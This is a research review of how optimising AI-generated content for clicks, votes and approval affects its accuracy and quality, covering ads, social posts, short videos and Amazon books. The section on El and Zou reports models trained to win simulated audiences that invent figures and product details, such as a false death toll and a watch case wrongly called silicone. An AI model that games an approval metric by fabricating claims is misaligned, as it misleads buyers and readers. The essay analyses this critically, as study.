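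*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar case exactly. As the number of variants grows, the winning variant's true value rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as selection settles on a rare, bad output that the proxy overrates. If the proxy instead overrates something the model already produces often, selection does harm from the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors have a thick tail, keeping fewer than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive, even if the measure and the goal are correlated at 0.9.

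More audience data improves the prediction, but only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its choices between pairs of answers. The benefit of optimising against those predictions grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, a producer with a thousand comparisons can get about 70% of the benefit available to one with a million, so small producers are at less of a disadvantage than one might expect.

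### Training on a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of twenty characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or article, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the messages that most characters chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the characters' comments.

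The table shows the results for text feedback on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem | Share of messages before training | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
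| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Numbers not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Numbers not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The biggest change was in Qwen's news posts, where the number with unsourced figures rose from about 17 to 49. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, although the article had reported at least 78. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The share of speeches with populist language also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

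El and Zou's abstract overstates the trade-off between sales and honesty. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 6.3% is a gain in win rate, not sales, and the 14.0% comes from a different training method. The 14.0% rise also amounts to only about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

Llama's news posts became more popular while containing fewer unsourced numbers, so gaining popularity did not require making things up. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with characters described only by details like age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average unsourced numbers in speeches did not. The study is therefore better evidence that training for approval fails to protect accuracy than that it always reduces accuracy. Each training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

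A simulated audience can't show what happens after the choice. These simulated customers spent no money, had to pick one of the two pitches, and never received the product, so they couldn't find out that a watch case sold as silicone was made of something else. Real customers who find this out can return the case, leave a one-star review and avoid the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might penalise invented details because they can draw on outside knowledge, and that a simulated audience may favour text in its own style.

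They checked one result with people. In 925 choices between pitches for 49 products, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, very close to the simulated figure. This supports using simulated customers to predict first impressions of a pitch. But nobody bought anything, and of all the tasks where misrepresentation or unsourced numbers increased, this one had the smallest increase. The check therefore does not show that invented claims won people over.

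### What models expect readers to like

El and Zou's models learned from an artificial audience. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when given only a prompt. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question, because all answers to popular questions get more votes, and divided the answers into four levels of engagement. They then asked models from four families to write an answer for each level.

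An AI system scored all the answers for logic (explicit claims and support), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (striking or memorable wording). When the models aimed for more engagement, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, engagement was positively associated with affect and expression and weakly negatively associated with logic. Zhang and colleagues call the models' tendency to add logic "logic overbinding".

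They also trained a predictor to estimate an AI answer's target level from these scores. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the targets of AI answers, but at −0.07 with the engagement of real answers. A predictor trained on real answers reached a correlation of 0.76 on the AI answers. The AI answers therefore contained some of the right cues, but the predictor trained on them gave too much weight to logic.

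To close the gap between AI and real answers, Zhang and colleagues had a model find over-explained passages, blank them out and rewrite them without changing the answer's position or facts. This reduced the differences between the scores of AI and real answers by 54.4% on average, but nobody posted the rewritten answers to see whether they would get more votes.

In a blind comparison, 100 people preferred the rewritten answers to matched real ones 67.4% of the time. But the original AI answers already won 60.4% of the time, and the confidence intervals overlap. So models that misjudged what earns votes could still write answers that people preferred in side-by-side comparisons.

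Votes may be the weaker guide to quality here. Ranking answers to the same question by votes still favors early answers and famous authors, and someone scrolling past may upvote a good joke over a thorough explanation. Explicit reasoning also helps readers check an answer. A model that learned to match real votes more closely might therefore write worse answers.

### Clicks on AI-made advertisements

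Facebook's advertising tool suggests variations on text that an advertiser has written. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta, Facebook's owner, describes training the text generator to get more clicks. The researchers used records of real people's clicks on past ads that differed only in their text to train a model to predict which ad would get more clicks. They then trained the generator to write text that the model predicted would do well. They had to penalise length because the generator otherwise tended to write too much.

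For ten weeks in 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama, a generator trained on real clicks, or one trained only to imitate selected examples. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, or about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from just under 1% to about 13%. The test shows that training on real clicks produced more clicks, but not that AI writes better ads than people, because both groups had AI suggestions. Jiang and colleagues wanted to increase purchases, but these were too rare to give a steady signal, so they used clicks as a proxy.

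*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, describes a test of a system that searched AI-generated pictures for an outdoor-activities company and kept those that suited the brand and had high predicted performance. According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), these pictures had an average click rate of 0.98% on Instagram, compared with 0.78% for AI pictures chosen for their looks and 0.65% for a professional designer's. Choosing for predicted performance therefore produced about a quarter more clicks than choosing for looks. Eighteen months later, without retraining, the system had a much smaller lead over the company's human-made campaign at the time, at 3.38% to 3.24%.

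In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) compared 4,633 ads by 202 advertisers on the Taboola network in mid-2023. They did not assign images at random, but they matched ads that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign. AI images had a click rate of 0.76% overall, compared with 0.65% for human-made ones, but the difference within the matched groups was not significant. AI images did better only when human raters did not think they looked like AI.

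For ads meant to produce purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in purchases per click. If the rate is the same, the extra clicks on successful AI images bring extra purchases, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) reports a larger advantage in another field test, where ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than experts' ads. The advantage over human work therefore varies a lot between tests, and there is little evidence on what people do after clicking.

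### Blind comparisons with human writers

Readers can prefer AI writing even when nobody has optimised it for clicks. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models imitated 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. The judges, 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers, did not know where the passages came from.

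The reported odds ratios for writing quality imply that, when the models had only instructions and examples, general readers chose the AI passage about 57% of the time and trained writers only about 27%. A count of likes from the general readers would have put the AI passages ahead, despite the trained writers' strong preference against them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on each author's complete works. General readers now chose the AI passage for its quality about 70% of the time, and trained writers did so 58% of the time. The trained writers switched to preferring the AI passages after the model had learned from good books, not from audience reactions. General readers barely agreed with one another in either version of the experiment, so their result reflects a modest majority among people with very different tastes. The passages were also short imitations, so the experiment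 can't show whether a model could sustain a novel.

### The kitsch argument

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that AI work can be popular and still seem hollow because language models produce kitsch, which has the outward features of art but aims at mass appeal. Kitsch evokes widely shared emotions, presents its subject familiarly and competently, and adds little to what the audience already associates with that subject. For example, an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet pleases its owner by bringing back a trip to Paris, however ordinary the magnet is.

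They argue that training leads to kitsch in two ways. Models learn to predict likely next words, which favours conventional phrasing and common themes. Developers then train them on which answers people prefer, which favours whatever most people like. This second stage resembles engagement-based ranking, except that it shapes the work before anyone publishes it.

Klinge and colleagues took ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition and had GPT-4o reduce each to a premise, then write a new story from the premise alone. The 101 readers, who did not know which story was which, enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of ratings. When asked which story was kitschier, readers who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged content picked the AI story in 85.1% of ratings, while those who took it to mean bad art picked it in only 31.8%.

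Some readers defined kitsch as work that is easy to take in. They preferred the AI story 80% of the time when they found it kitschier, and 52% of the time when they found the human one kitschier. This fits the idea that people like such stories because they are easy to read, although readers may also find a story easier to read because they already like it.

The experiment supports the claim about GPT-4o's stories better than the claim about training. It used ten pairs and one model, whereas a test of whether training is the cause would compare models before and after preference training. Klinge and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a training method that would solve the problem. The trained writers who came to prefer AI passages are some evidence against this view, though a defender of the kitsch argument could reply that imitating a famous author's style is typical of kitsch.

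### A gamed metric or a satisfied audience

These results can mean that AI has gamed the metric or that audiences are getting what they like. Gaming better describes the example of the silicone watch case, because someone who chooses it for the material would probably choose differently if they knew that the seller's model had made up the claim about the material. The same goes for a reader who shares a news post because of a false death toll.

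It is harder to say that anyone gamed the flash fiction readers. They read both stories and usually enjoyed the AI one more, and neither story contained product claims that could turn out false. One can still think the human story was better, but only by giving critics' standards more weight than readers' enjoyment.

The blind studies leave open whether readers would feel the same later. Researchers could ask them a month afterwards which story they remembered or wanted to read again. The studies also compared one AI item with one human item, and a reader who prefers the more familiar story in one pair may tire of similar stories after reading fifty. A feed that learned from the reader's first few choices could easily recommend that many similar stories.

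## Field data from free feeds: posts, images and short videos

Readers in the blind comparisons had to choose between two items. People scrolling a free feed can ignore most of what they see, and their reactions influence what producers make next. Researchers can count millions of these reactions, but they seldom know whether people were glad to have seen a post.

### AI writing on LinkedIn

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) covers 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors. The posts date from June 2025 to February 2026. Each has at least 50 words, because AI detectors work poorly on short texts. Engagement here means reactions, such as likes, plus comments.

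The detector, EditLens, estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of four classes, numbered from 0 (human-written) to 3 (AI-generated). A post's AI score is the average of the class numbers, weighted by those probabilities and divided by 3, so it runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 can mean that AI edited the post substantially, or that EditLens rates fully human and fully AI as equally likely.

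Wu and colleagues also ran EditLens on 109,355 posts from before the release of ChatGPT. It classified 6.6% of them as AI-generated, which must be false positives, and only 42% as human-written. It classified 23% of the recent posts as AI-generated, and their average score was 0.50, compared with 0.39 for the older posts. The detector therefore detects a real change in how people write on LinkedIn, but its score for any single post is unreliable.

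People who use a lot of AI differ from other users in their subjects, countries and habits, so Wu and colleagues compared each post with other posts by the same author, using 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. Posts with an AI score 0.1 higher got 1.5% more engagement on average. This is a small effect. For the median post in the full sample, which had 76 reactions and comments, it would mean about one more reaction or comment.

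Comparing different authors gives a less consistent result. Among authors with equal follower counts, those whose average AI score was 0.1 higher got about 3.5% fewer reactions per post but about 13% more comments. Follower counts are missing for most posts, so this comparison is weaker than the one within authors. But it suggests that a feed giving a lot of weight to comments would favour heavy AI users more than one that counts likes.

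### Why the AI posts did better

AI posts differed from the same author's other posts in several ways that affect engagement. The table gives approximate figures for the main ones.

| Feature | Change when the AI score is 0.1 higher | Engagement of posts with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.0% more words | 24% more for a post twice as long |
| Link | 11.9% less likely | 17% less |
| Request to comment | 3.1% more likely | 23% more |
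| Request to share | 1.6% more likely | 9% more |
| Request to follow | 5.0% more likely | 9% more |

Wu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the extra engagement such features account for. The method multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's association with engagement. If doubling a post's length brings 24% more engagement, 3.0% more words bring about 0.9% more. Links appear in 23% of posts, so an 11.9% drop removes them from about 2.7 posts in a hundred. Each of those posts gains about a fifth in engagement, which raises the average by about 0.5%. Together, length and links account for about 1.4 of the 1.5 percentage points.

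The full analysis covers ten features. Length accounts for 59.9% of the association between AI score and engagement, links for 34.0%, and requests for engagement for 4.8%. Formatting and sentiment have small effects in the opposite direction, so the ten features together account for 92.4%. For comments alone, they account for 72.4%.

This suggests the wording of AI posts has little special appeal. An author who wrote an equally long post by hand, without a link, could expect about the same engagement. But the data are observational, so they can't show that AI caused the difference. Someone with big news may write a longer post, ask AI to polish it, and get more reactions because of the news.

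Wu and colleagues did not measure quality, and they note that more engagement does not necessarily mean better posts. A longer post may be more informative or just padded. A link may take readers to the evidence for a claim, so removing it can make a post less useful while increasing its engagement. The platform may contribute to this increase if it shows posts with links to fewer people because links take readers to other sites.

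### Authors who changed their use of AI

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors who had each published at least four posts. They split each author's posting period in half and compared three groups of authors: those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 between the halves, those whose score fell by at least 0.1, and those whose score changed by less than 0.02.

| Change from first to second half | AI score rose | AI score barely changed | AI score fell |
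|---|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 6,616 | 9,460 | 6,314 |
| Engagement per post | +5.6% | +1.9% | −6.4% |
| Comments per post | +7.9% | +1.2% | −10.7% |
| Words per post | +6.8% | +1.3% | −4.1% |
| Number of posts | +10.7% | −5.7% | +4.5% |

Authors whose AI scores rose published 10.7% more posts and got 5.6% more engagement per post, or roughly 17% more engagement in total. An author who wants attention therefore has two reasons to use AI, and the ability to post more is the larger one.

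But the table may be weaker evidence about taking up AI than it seems. The typical author had only seven posts, and the two groups changed by the same amount in opposite directions, with the average score rising from 0.41 to 0.58 in one and falling from 0.58 to 0.41 in the other. This pattern would be expected if many authors had not changed their habits and more of their high-scoring posts happened to fall in one half. The table would then largely repeat the comparison between posts by the same author. The authors whose scores fell also posted more often than before, which is hard to explain by AI making people more productive.

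### When researchers also measure quality

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) did measure quality in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, although their study is not about AI. They collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They measured quality with a rating of each site's reliability that combined the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

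They too compared posts by the same user, measuring engagement by likes and reshares. On all seven platforms, a user's links to less reliable sites got more engagement than their links to more reliable ones. With all platforms combined, links to the least reliable sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the most reliable.

Ranking algorithms can't be the whole explanation. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. X was the only one of the seven platforms with data on views. Less reliable links also got more views there, but the association between quality and views was only about a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that people may prefer news that is novel, negative or moralising.

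The result comes more from comparatively low engagement with famous, reliable outlets than from high engagement with unreliable ones. The reliable outlets with low engagement included the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters, and paywalls did not explain the overall pattern. Readers may already have seen those stories elsewhere, in which case low engagement is weak evidence of an article's quality. Because the ratings are for whole sites, the study can't show whether people preferred the worse articles within a site.

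Reliable news still got far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it. This matters if AI changes the mix of posts. Suppose 10% of links go to unreliable sites and each gets 7% more engagement than a reliable one. Unreliable sites then receive 10.6% of all engagement. If their share of links rises to 50%, they receive about 52%. With a gap this small, their share of engagement depends mostly on their share of links, and reactions do almost nothing to filter them out.

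Experts can also judge single items. In *Community-Aware Assessment of Social Textual Engagement and Resonance* (2026), Li, Zhao and other researchers at the Chinese video site Bilibili had ten content specialists rate 1,485 videos from a large video platform. The specialists considered production, emotional or entertainment value, useful information and storytelling. They rated 10.6% of the videos excellent, 17.0% good, 38.6% average and 33.7% poor.

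Some of the videos the experts marked down were very popular. In one, a presenter unboxed an art book and offered a copy as a prize, but only if the video got at least 80 likes and 10 comments. Another was a sleep-themed livestream that they found suggestive. The comments on both were full of praise. The like count was clearly a poor measure of quality for the prize draw video, because a viewer could like it just to win a book.

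Li and colleagues give examples of popular videos with low ratings but don't report how common such videos are, so their study can't show how often engagement misleads. They also report that positive comments correlate strongly with expert ratings. That would make the content of comments a better guide to quality than the number of comments, but the experts had read popular comments before rating the videos, which probably strengthened the correlation.

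### AI images and copied videos

AI images were already attracting large audiences on Facebook in 2023. In a 2024 study, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. Some of the pages used the images to send people to low-quality websites, and others tried to sell products that did not exist. In the third quarter of 2023, one post with an AI image was among the 20 most viewed on Facebook, with 40 million views. Facebook also recommended such images to people who did not follow the pages and did not realise the images were AI-generated.

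DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that posted a lot of AI images, so their study shows that such images can spread widely, but not that they do better than photographs. Later research on Instagram suggests that format may matter more than origin. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (Chowdhury and Chang, 2026) cites a study of images about the 2024 US presidential election, in which being a meme predicted engagement more strongly than being made by AI.

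Their own study covers AI videos that show footballers as anime characters. They collected 2,021 Instagram posts from April to August 2026 by searching for "anime" and "world cup". They checked a random sample of 100 videos and found that all were made by AI. The posts had about 490 million views in total, an average of about 240,000 each. The study has no human-made videos for comparison, so these figures show only that the posts had a large audience.

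Of the 1,548 videos that Chowdhury and Chang could check for reuse, 772 shared images with at least one other video in the sample. After adjusting for the number of followers and the time since posting, the second post in each group of videos that shared images typically got 29% as many views and 11% as many likes as the first. Third and later posts got 14% as many views and 4% as many likes as the first.

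Video quality is unlikely to explain such large gaps, because the posts used much of the same material. Some viewers had probably seen that material before, and Instagram says its recommendations favour the original over copies it recognises as identical. As in the Music Lab experiment, similar items can get very different counts depending on when and where people come across them.

Copying can still be worthwhile despite the lower response. If the copying account had four times as many followers as the original account, its copy would get slightly more views per day than the original post did, and it wouldn't have to make anything.

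### AI videos in a new account's feed

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, set up a new TikTok account and reviewed the first 500 videos in its "For You" feed. It classified 294 of them, or 59%, as AI slop. The results date from May 2026.

Kapwing counted a video as slop if it had obviously AI-generated visuals, or if it was a low-quality compilation with a clearly AI-generated script and voiceover. Taken literally, this definition includes even an excellent film if its visuals are obviously AI-generated, and it can exclude a terrible one whose visuals look real. The 59% is therefore closer to a count of recognisable AI videos than to a measure of quality.

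Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* describes a similar test of YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, with results from October 2025. Of the first 500 videos, 104 (21%) were AI-generated. Kapwing also classified 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical videos, whether or not AI had made them. The claim that TikTok shows new users about three times as much AI slop as YouTube comes from comparing the two tests. They took place about seven months apart, so some of the gap may reflect the spread of AI video in between rather than a difference between the platforms.

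Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, points out that the TikTok figure comes from a single account. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, notes that the coding is subjective and that Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject, but adds that TikTok had not disputed the findings. Kapwing's interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though not evidence that Kapwing miscounted.

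Other counts of AI videos give very different shares because they measure different things. According to the Daily Dot, 278 of the 15,000 trending YouTube channels that Kapwing examined (less than 2%) were AI slop channels. Kapwing cites a Guardian finding that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI content. The most successful channels have often had years to build an audience, whereas a new channel can fill up with AI videos in weeks.

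### What a new account can show

An account with no history shows what a platform recommends when it knows almost nothing about the user. TikTok says it starts new users with popular videos suitable for a broad audience, adjusted for location and language. This feed is worth studying because it gives all users their first impression of TikTok.

It is much weaker evidence of what ordinary users see. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* cites research on data donated by 347 TikTok users, which found that follows and likes quickly narrowed their feeds. Kapwing's second test suggests that this narrowing could matter a lot. It checked 10,742 videos from popular tags in 20 categories and found that the share of slop varied widely between categories.

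| TikTok category | Share of videos classified as AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

If these shares carried over to personal feeds, someone who watched only fashion and fitness would see almost no AI slop. Someone who split their time equally between fashion and science would see about 18%, which is still far below the 59%.

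Even the first 500 videos are partly personalised. TikTok uses scrolling behaviour as a signal, so a researcher who stops to work out whether a video is AI may look interested in it and be shown more like it. Kapwing does not say how long it spent on each video. One account also can't show how much the result would vary between countries, days or phones.

Academic audits deal with some of these problems by running test accounts, known as sock puppets, whose behaviour the researchers control. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) uses this method in TikTok's mobile app to study how much control users have over their feeds. To measure exposure to AI content, researchers could run many accounts that watch every video for the same length of time, then vary one behaviour at a time. Donated data from real users would still be better evidence of what people see.

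A new account's feed also can't show whether a platform favours AI videos unless we know their share of the videos available to recommend. A feed with 59% AI videos would under-represent them if they made up 90% of new uploads, but over-represent them if they made up 30%. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing, but that count alone doesn't give their share of all videos. Kapwing says of its YouTube test that only Google can explain whether the result reflects the algorithm or the number of uploads.

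Kapwing counted the videos that appeared in the feed. It did not ask anyone whether they wanted to see them, so the count doesn't measure whether people liked them.

### How producers make money

Platforms pay creators partly by how many people watch, so a producer can earn money without a loyal audience. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* describes Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a student in the Philippines who makes AI videos about a kitten and its muscular father. Garilao posts one or two clips a day and spends an hour or two on each. In its best month, the channel earned $9,000, more than Garilao would expect to earn in a year in an entry-level job. That works out to roughly $150 to $300 per new clip.

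Garilao writes the stories and seems to enjoy the work. The channel has nearly 600,000 subscribers, and some of them presumably like the kitten, so a high view count could reflect real enjoyment even if critics see the videos as slop.

Estimates for the biggest channels are much higher but doubtful. Kapwing puts the annual income of Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a monkey, at $4.25 million. The channel had 2.07 billion views, most of them probably recent, so the estimate works out to about $2 per thousand views. At that rate, Garilao's nearly 500 million views would have earned about $1 million, or more than nine years' income at $9,000 a month. Payments vary with the audience's country and the type of video, and the estimate is only valid if the monkey channel earns money from its views. The Daily Dot's figure of $117 million a year for all 278 AI slop channels also uses Kapwing's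 estimates, so it may be far too high as well.

Other producers rely more on volume. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed an entrepreneur called Xiaonan, who runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each and earned over $5,500 from TikTok in one month. Xiaonan describes this as earning from a "productivity gap", which means publishing far more than people who don't use AI. Some producers run dozens of accounts aimed at different countries.

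Producers can also reduce the risk that a video fails, for example by taking videos already popular on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, adding AI translation and narration, and posting them on TikTok. Many of these get hundreds of thousands of views or more, despite clumsy dubbing and subtitles full of mistakes. In effect, Douyin's users have already tested the videos, at no cost to the TikTok producer.

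Xiaonan also earns money from tutorials, which give followers prompts, headlines, hashtags and tips for avoiding platform rules. Many of the buyers are unemployed people, housewives and college students looking for work they can do at home. Someone who sells such lessons has a reason to talk up their own earnings, and gets paid whether or not the students' videos succeed. The lessons also spread the same templates. Tang and Wikström found hundreds of AI videos on TikTok showing pets doing the same motorbike dance.

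Examples of huge success are easy to find. 404 Media reported a count of 400 TikTok videos with AI-generated audio of Donald Trump and Elon Musk that together had more than 700 million views, an average of about 1.75 million each. But these came from about two dozen accounts that someone had noticed, and accounts with few views rarely get press coverage. The supply could keep growing even if the average producer earns almost nothing, as long as new people believe they will do better.

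Platforms have mixed incentives. AI videos bring in advertising money too, but advertisers may not want to appear beside slop. Hutchinson writes in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (2026) that companies encourage the use of AI while trying to limit the slop. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named managing AI slop as a priority for 2026, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026). A Meta executive, by contrast, expected AI accounts to exist on Meta's platforms much as human ones do. Several platforms now label some AI content or let users ask for less of it.

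In 2025, YouTube also widened its rule against paying for "repetitive" content to cover "inauthentic" content, which includes mass-produced videos. Such a rule can end payment for a video while leaving it online, but Michigan Public quotes the technology researcher Casey Fiesler as saying that nothing in the change explicitly targets AI. Producers can also still profit from views in other ways. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel with about 2 billion views, appears to link to an online shop that pays commission on sales.

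## Field data from markets where people pay: books and images

A short video takes a few seconds to watch, while a book takes both time and money, so a buyer has more reason to think before choosing. If payment filters out weak work, AI items should do worse in a shop than in a free feed. Researchers found roughly this for books on Amazon, but not for stock images.

### AI books on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel tested their model, which treats each new book as another draw, on English-language e-books on Amazon. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. AI can't explain all of the growth, because releases had already reached about 120,000 a month by late 2022, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Travel books increased most, with nine times as many releases in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest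 month of 2022.

Amazon shows only part of a long list of search results, so Reimers and Waldfogel took ten random pages, or 160 books, for each month in each of 30 categories. This gave them 331,360 books, which they weighted to represent all ten million releases from 2020 to 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these books through the AI detector Pangram and counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified its preview as entirely human.

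Pangram flagged almost no books from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so false positives seem rare. The share it flagged reached 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. If human output had stayed at 100,000 books a month while the total rose to 300,000, two-thirds of the books would be AI books, which is close to Pangram's figure for 2025. The test can miss books whose AI text starts after the preview.

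The main measure of popularity was the number of people who had rated a book. AI books had 5.9 ratings on average and human books 81.9, but many of the human books had been collecting ratings for longer. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after its release. By that estimate, AI books had 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month. They also had 0.2 fewer stars and worse sales ranks, even though they cost about half as much on average.

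People who buy AI books may rate them less often, so Reimers and Waldfogel also compared sales ranks, which don't depend on ratings. Among books with a sales rank, the rank number of AI books was about 35% higher, which means lower sales. It was more than twice as high when the comparison allowed for books with no recent sales. Differences in rank don't measure differences in copies sold, so neither figure can be compared directly with the 61%.

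### Weaker authors or weaker books

AI books could be less popular because AI makes a book worse or because less successful authors use AI more. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel checked 9,120 books from 2023 to 2025 for AI use in eight small subcategories, such as fantasy and world history, and followed each author from book to book. Authors who had published before 2023 used AI in about 10% of their new books, while newcomers used it in more than 40%. Among the established authors, those whose earlier books had sold poorly used it most.

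In 2023, AI books in these subcategories had 89% fewer ratings than human books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the AI books had only 35% fewer. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between the authors who used AI and those who didn't. The remaining 35% may not all be caused by AI either, since authors may save AI for the books they care about least.

*‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a similar pattern in smartphone apps. Dennis Zhang, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, estimated that AI coding agents had increased the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026, yet fewer apps were getting more than ten reviews. One of Zhang's explanations is that AI lets inexperienced people publish apps. The data can't show whether this is the cause.

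The gap for books is also narrowing. By 2025, AI books had 78% fewer ratings than human ones, and the gap between books by the same author had shrunk to roughly 30%. Authors who had already published several AI books did not do clearly better with the next one, so Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing to better AI rather than practice. If a platform had learned in 2023 to treat AI text as a sign of an unpopular book, that rule would have been less reliable by 2025.

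### From "quality" to "usage"

Readers may still gain from the extra books, even if the average one is less popular. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the influx made no clear difference to the popularity of the top 200 new books in each category and month, but that lower-ranked books were more popular than books at the same ranks had been before. Their estimate of how much readers gain has changed a lot between versions of the paper.

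| Version | Word in the title | AI detection | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Quality | No | A quarter to a half, in steady state |
| May 2026 | Quality | Yes | 7.23% for 2025 releases |
| Latest revision | Usage | Yes | "only modestly" |

The first two estimates measure different things. In January, Reimers and Waldfogel had no direct evidence of which books contained AI text, so they compared books from before and after the arrival of language models. From this they estimated the long-run gain if books kept coming out in the new way. The comparison attributed every change to AI, including extra books that established authors may have written by hand.

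In May, the researchers could identify the AI books and remove them. They compared the value of all books released in a year with the value of the human-written ones alone. AI books added 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on how willing readers are to swap one book for another. It covers only that year's new books, so the gain is smaller as a share of everything people read.

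The change of title matters more for judging engagement. In May, the abstract of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper said that AI books "have lower quality", but by quality the paper meant whatever induces people to buy a book. The latest abstract says they "are less used", which is what the data show. To test whether sales can identify good books, we need a measure of quality that doesn't come from sales, and the only one in the study is the star rating.

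The word also affects the estimate of surplus, since the formula counts every purchase as a benefit, even when a reader buys a guide to wild mushrooms, finds that half of it is wrong and throws it away.

### Genre novels with a full-text check

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, checked whole books for AI text instead of previews. They studied 14,419 self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher gave them daily sales figures up to June 2026. They split each novel into passages, ran these through Pangram, and classified the novel as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of them.

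Their figures for different cut-offs let us split the novels into four groups. Sales cover any pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

| Passages flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Sales per title, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| 25% to 50% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0.85 |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

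Novels with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of sales and 10% of the top-selling 5%. Most of the shortfall came from books that were more than half AI. Novels with a little AI text sold almost as well as the average, so sales would hardly help distinguish authors who use AI to polish a chapter from those who don't use it.

The true gap is probably wider, because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that hardly anyone bought, those that had never reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking. If AI books fail more often than human ones, leaving out the failures makes AI books look better than they are.

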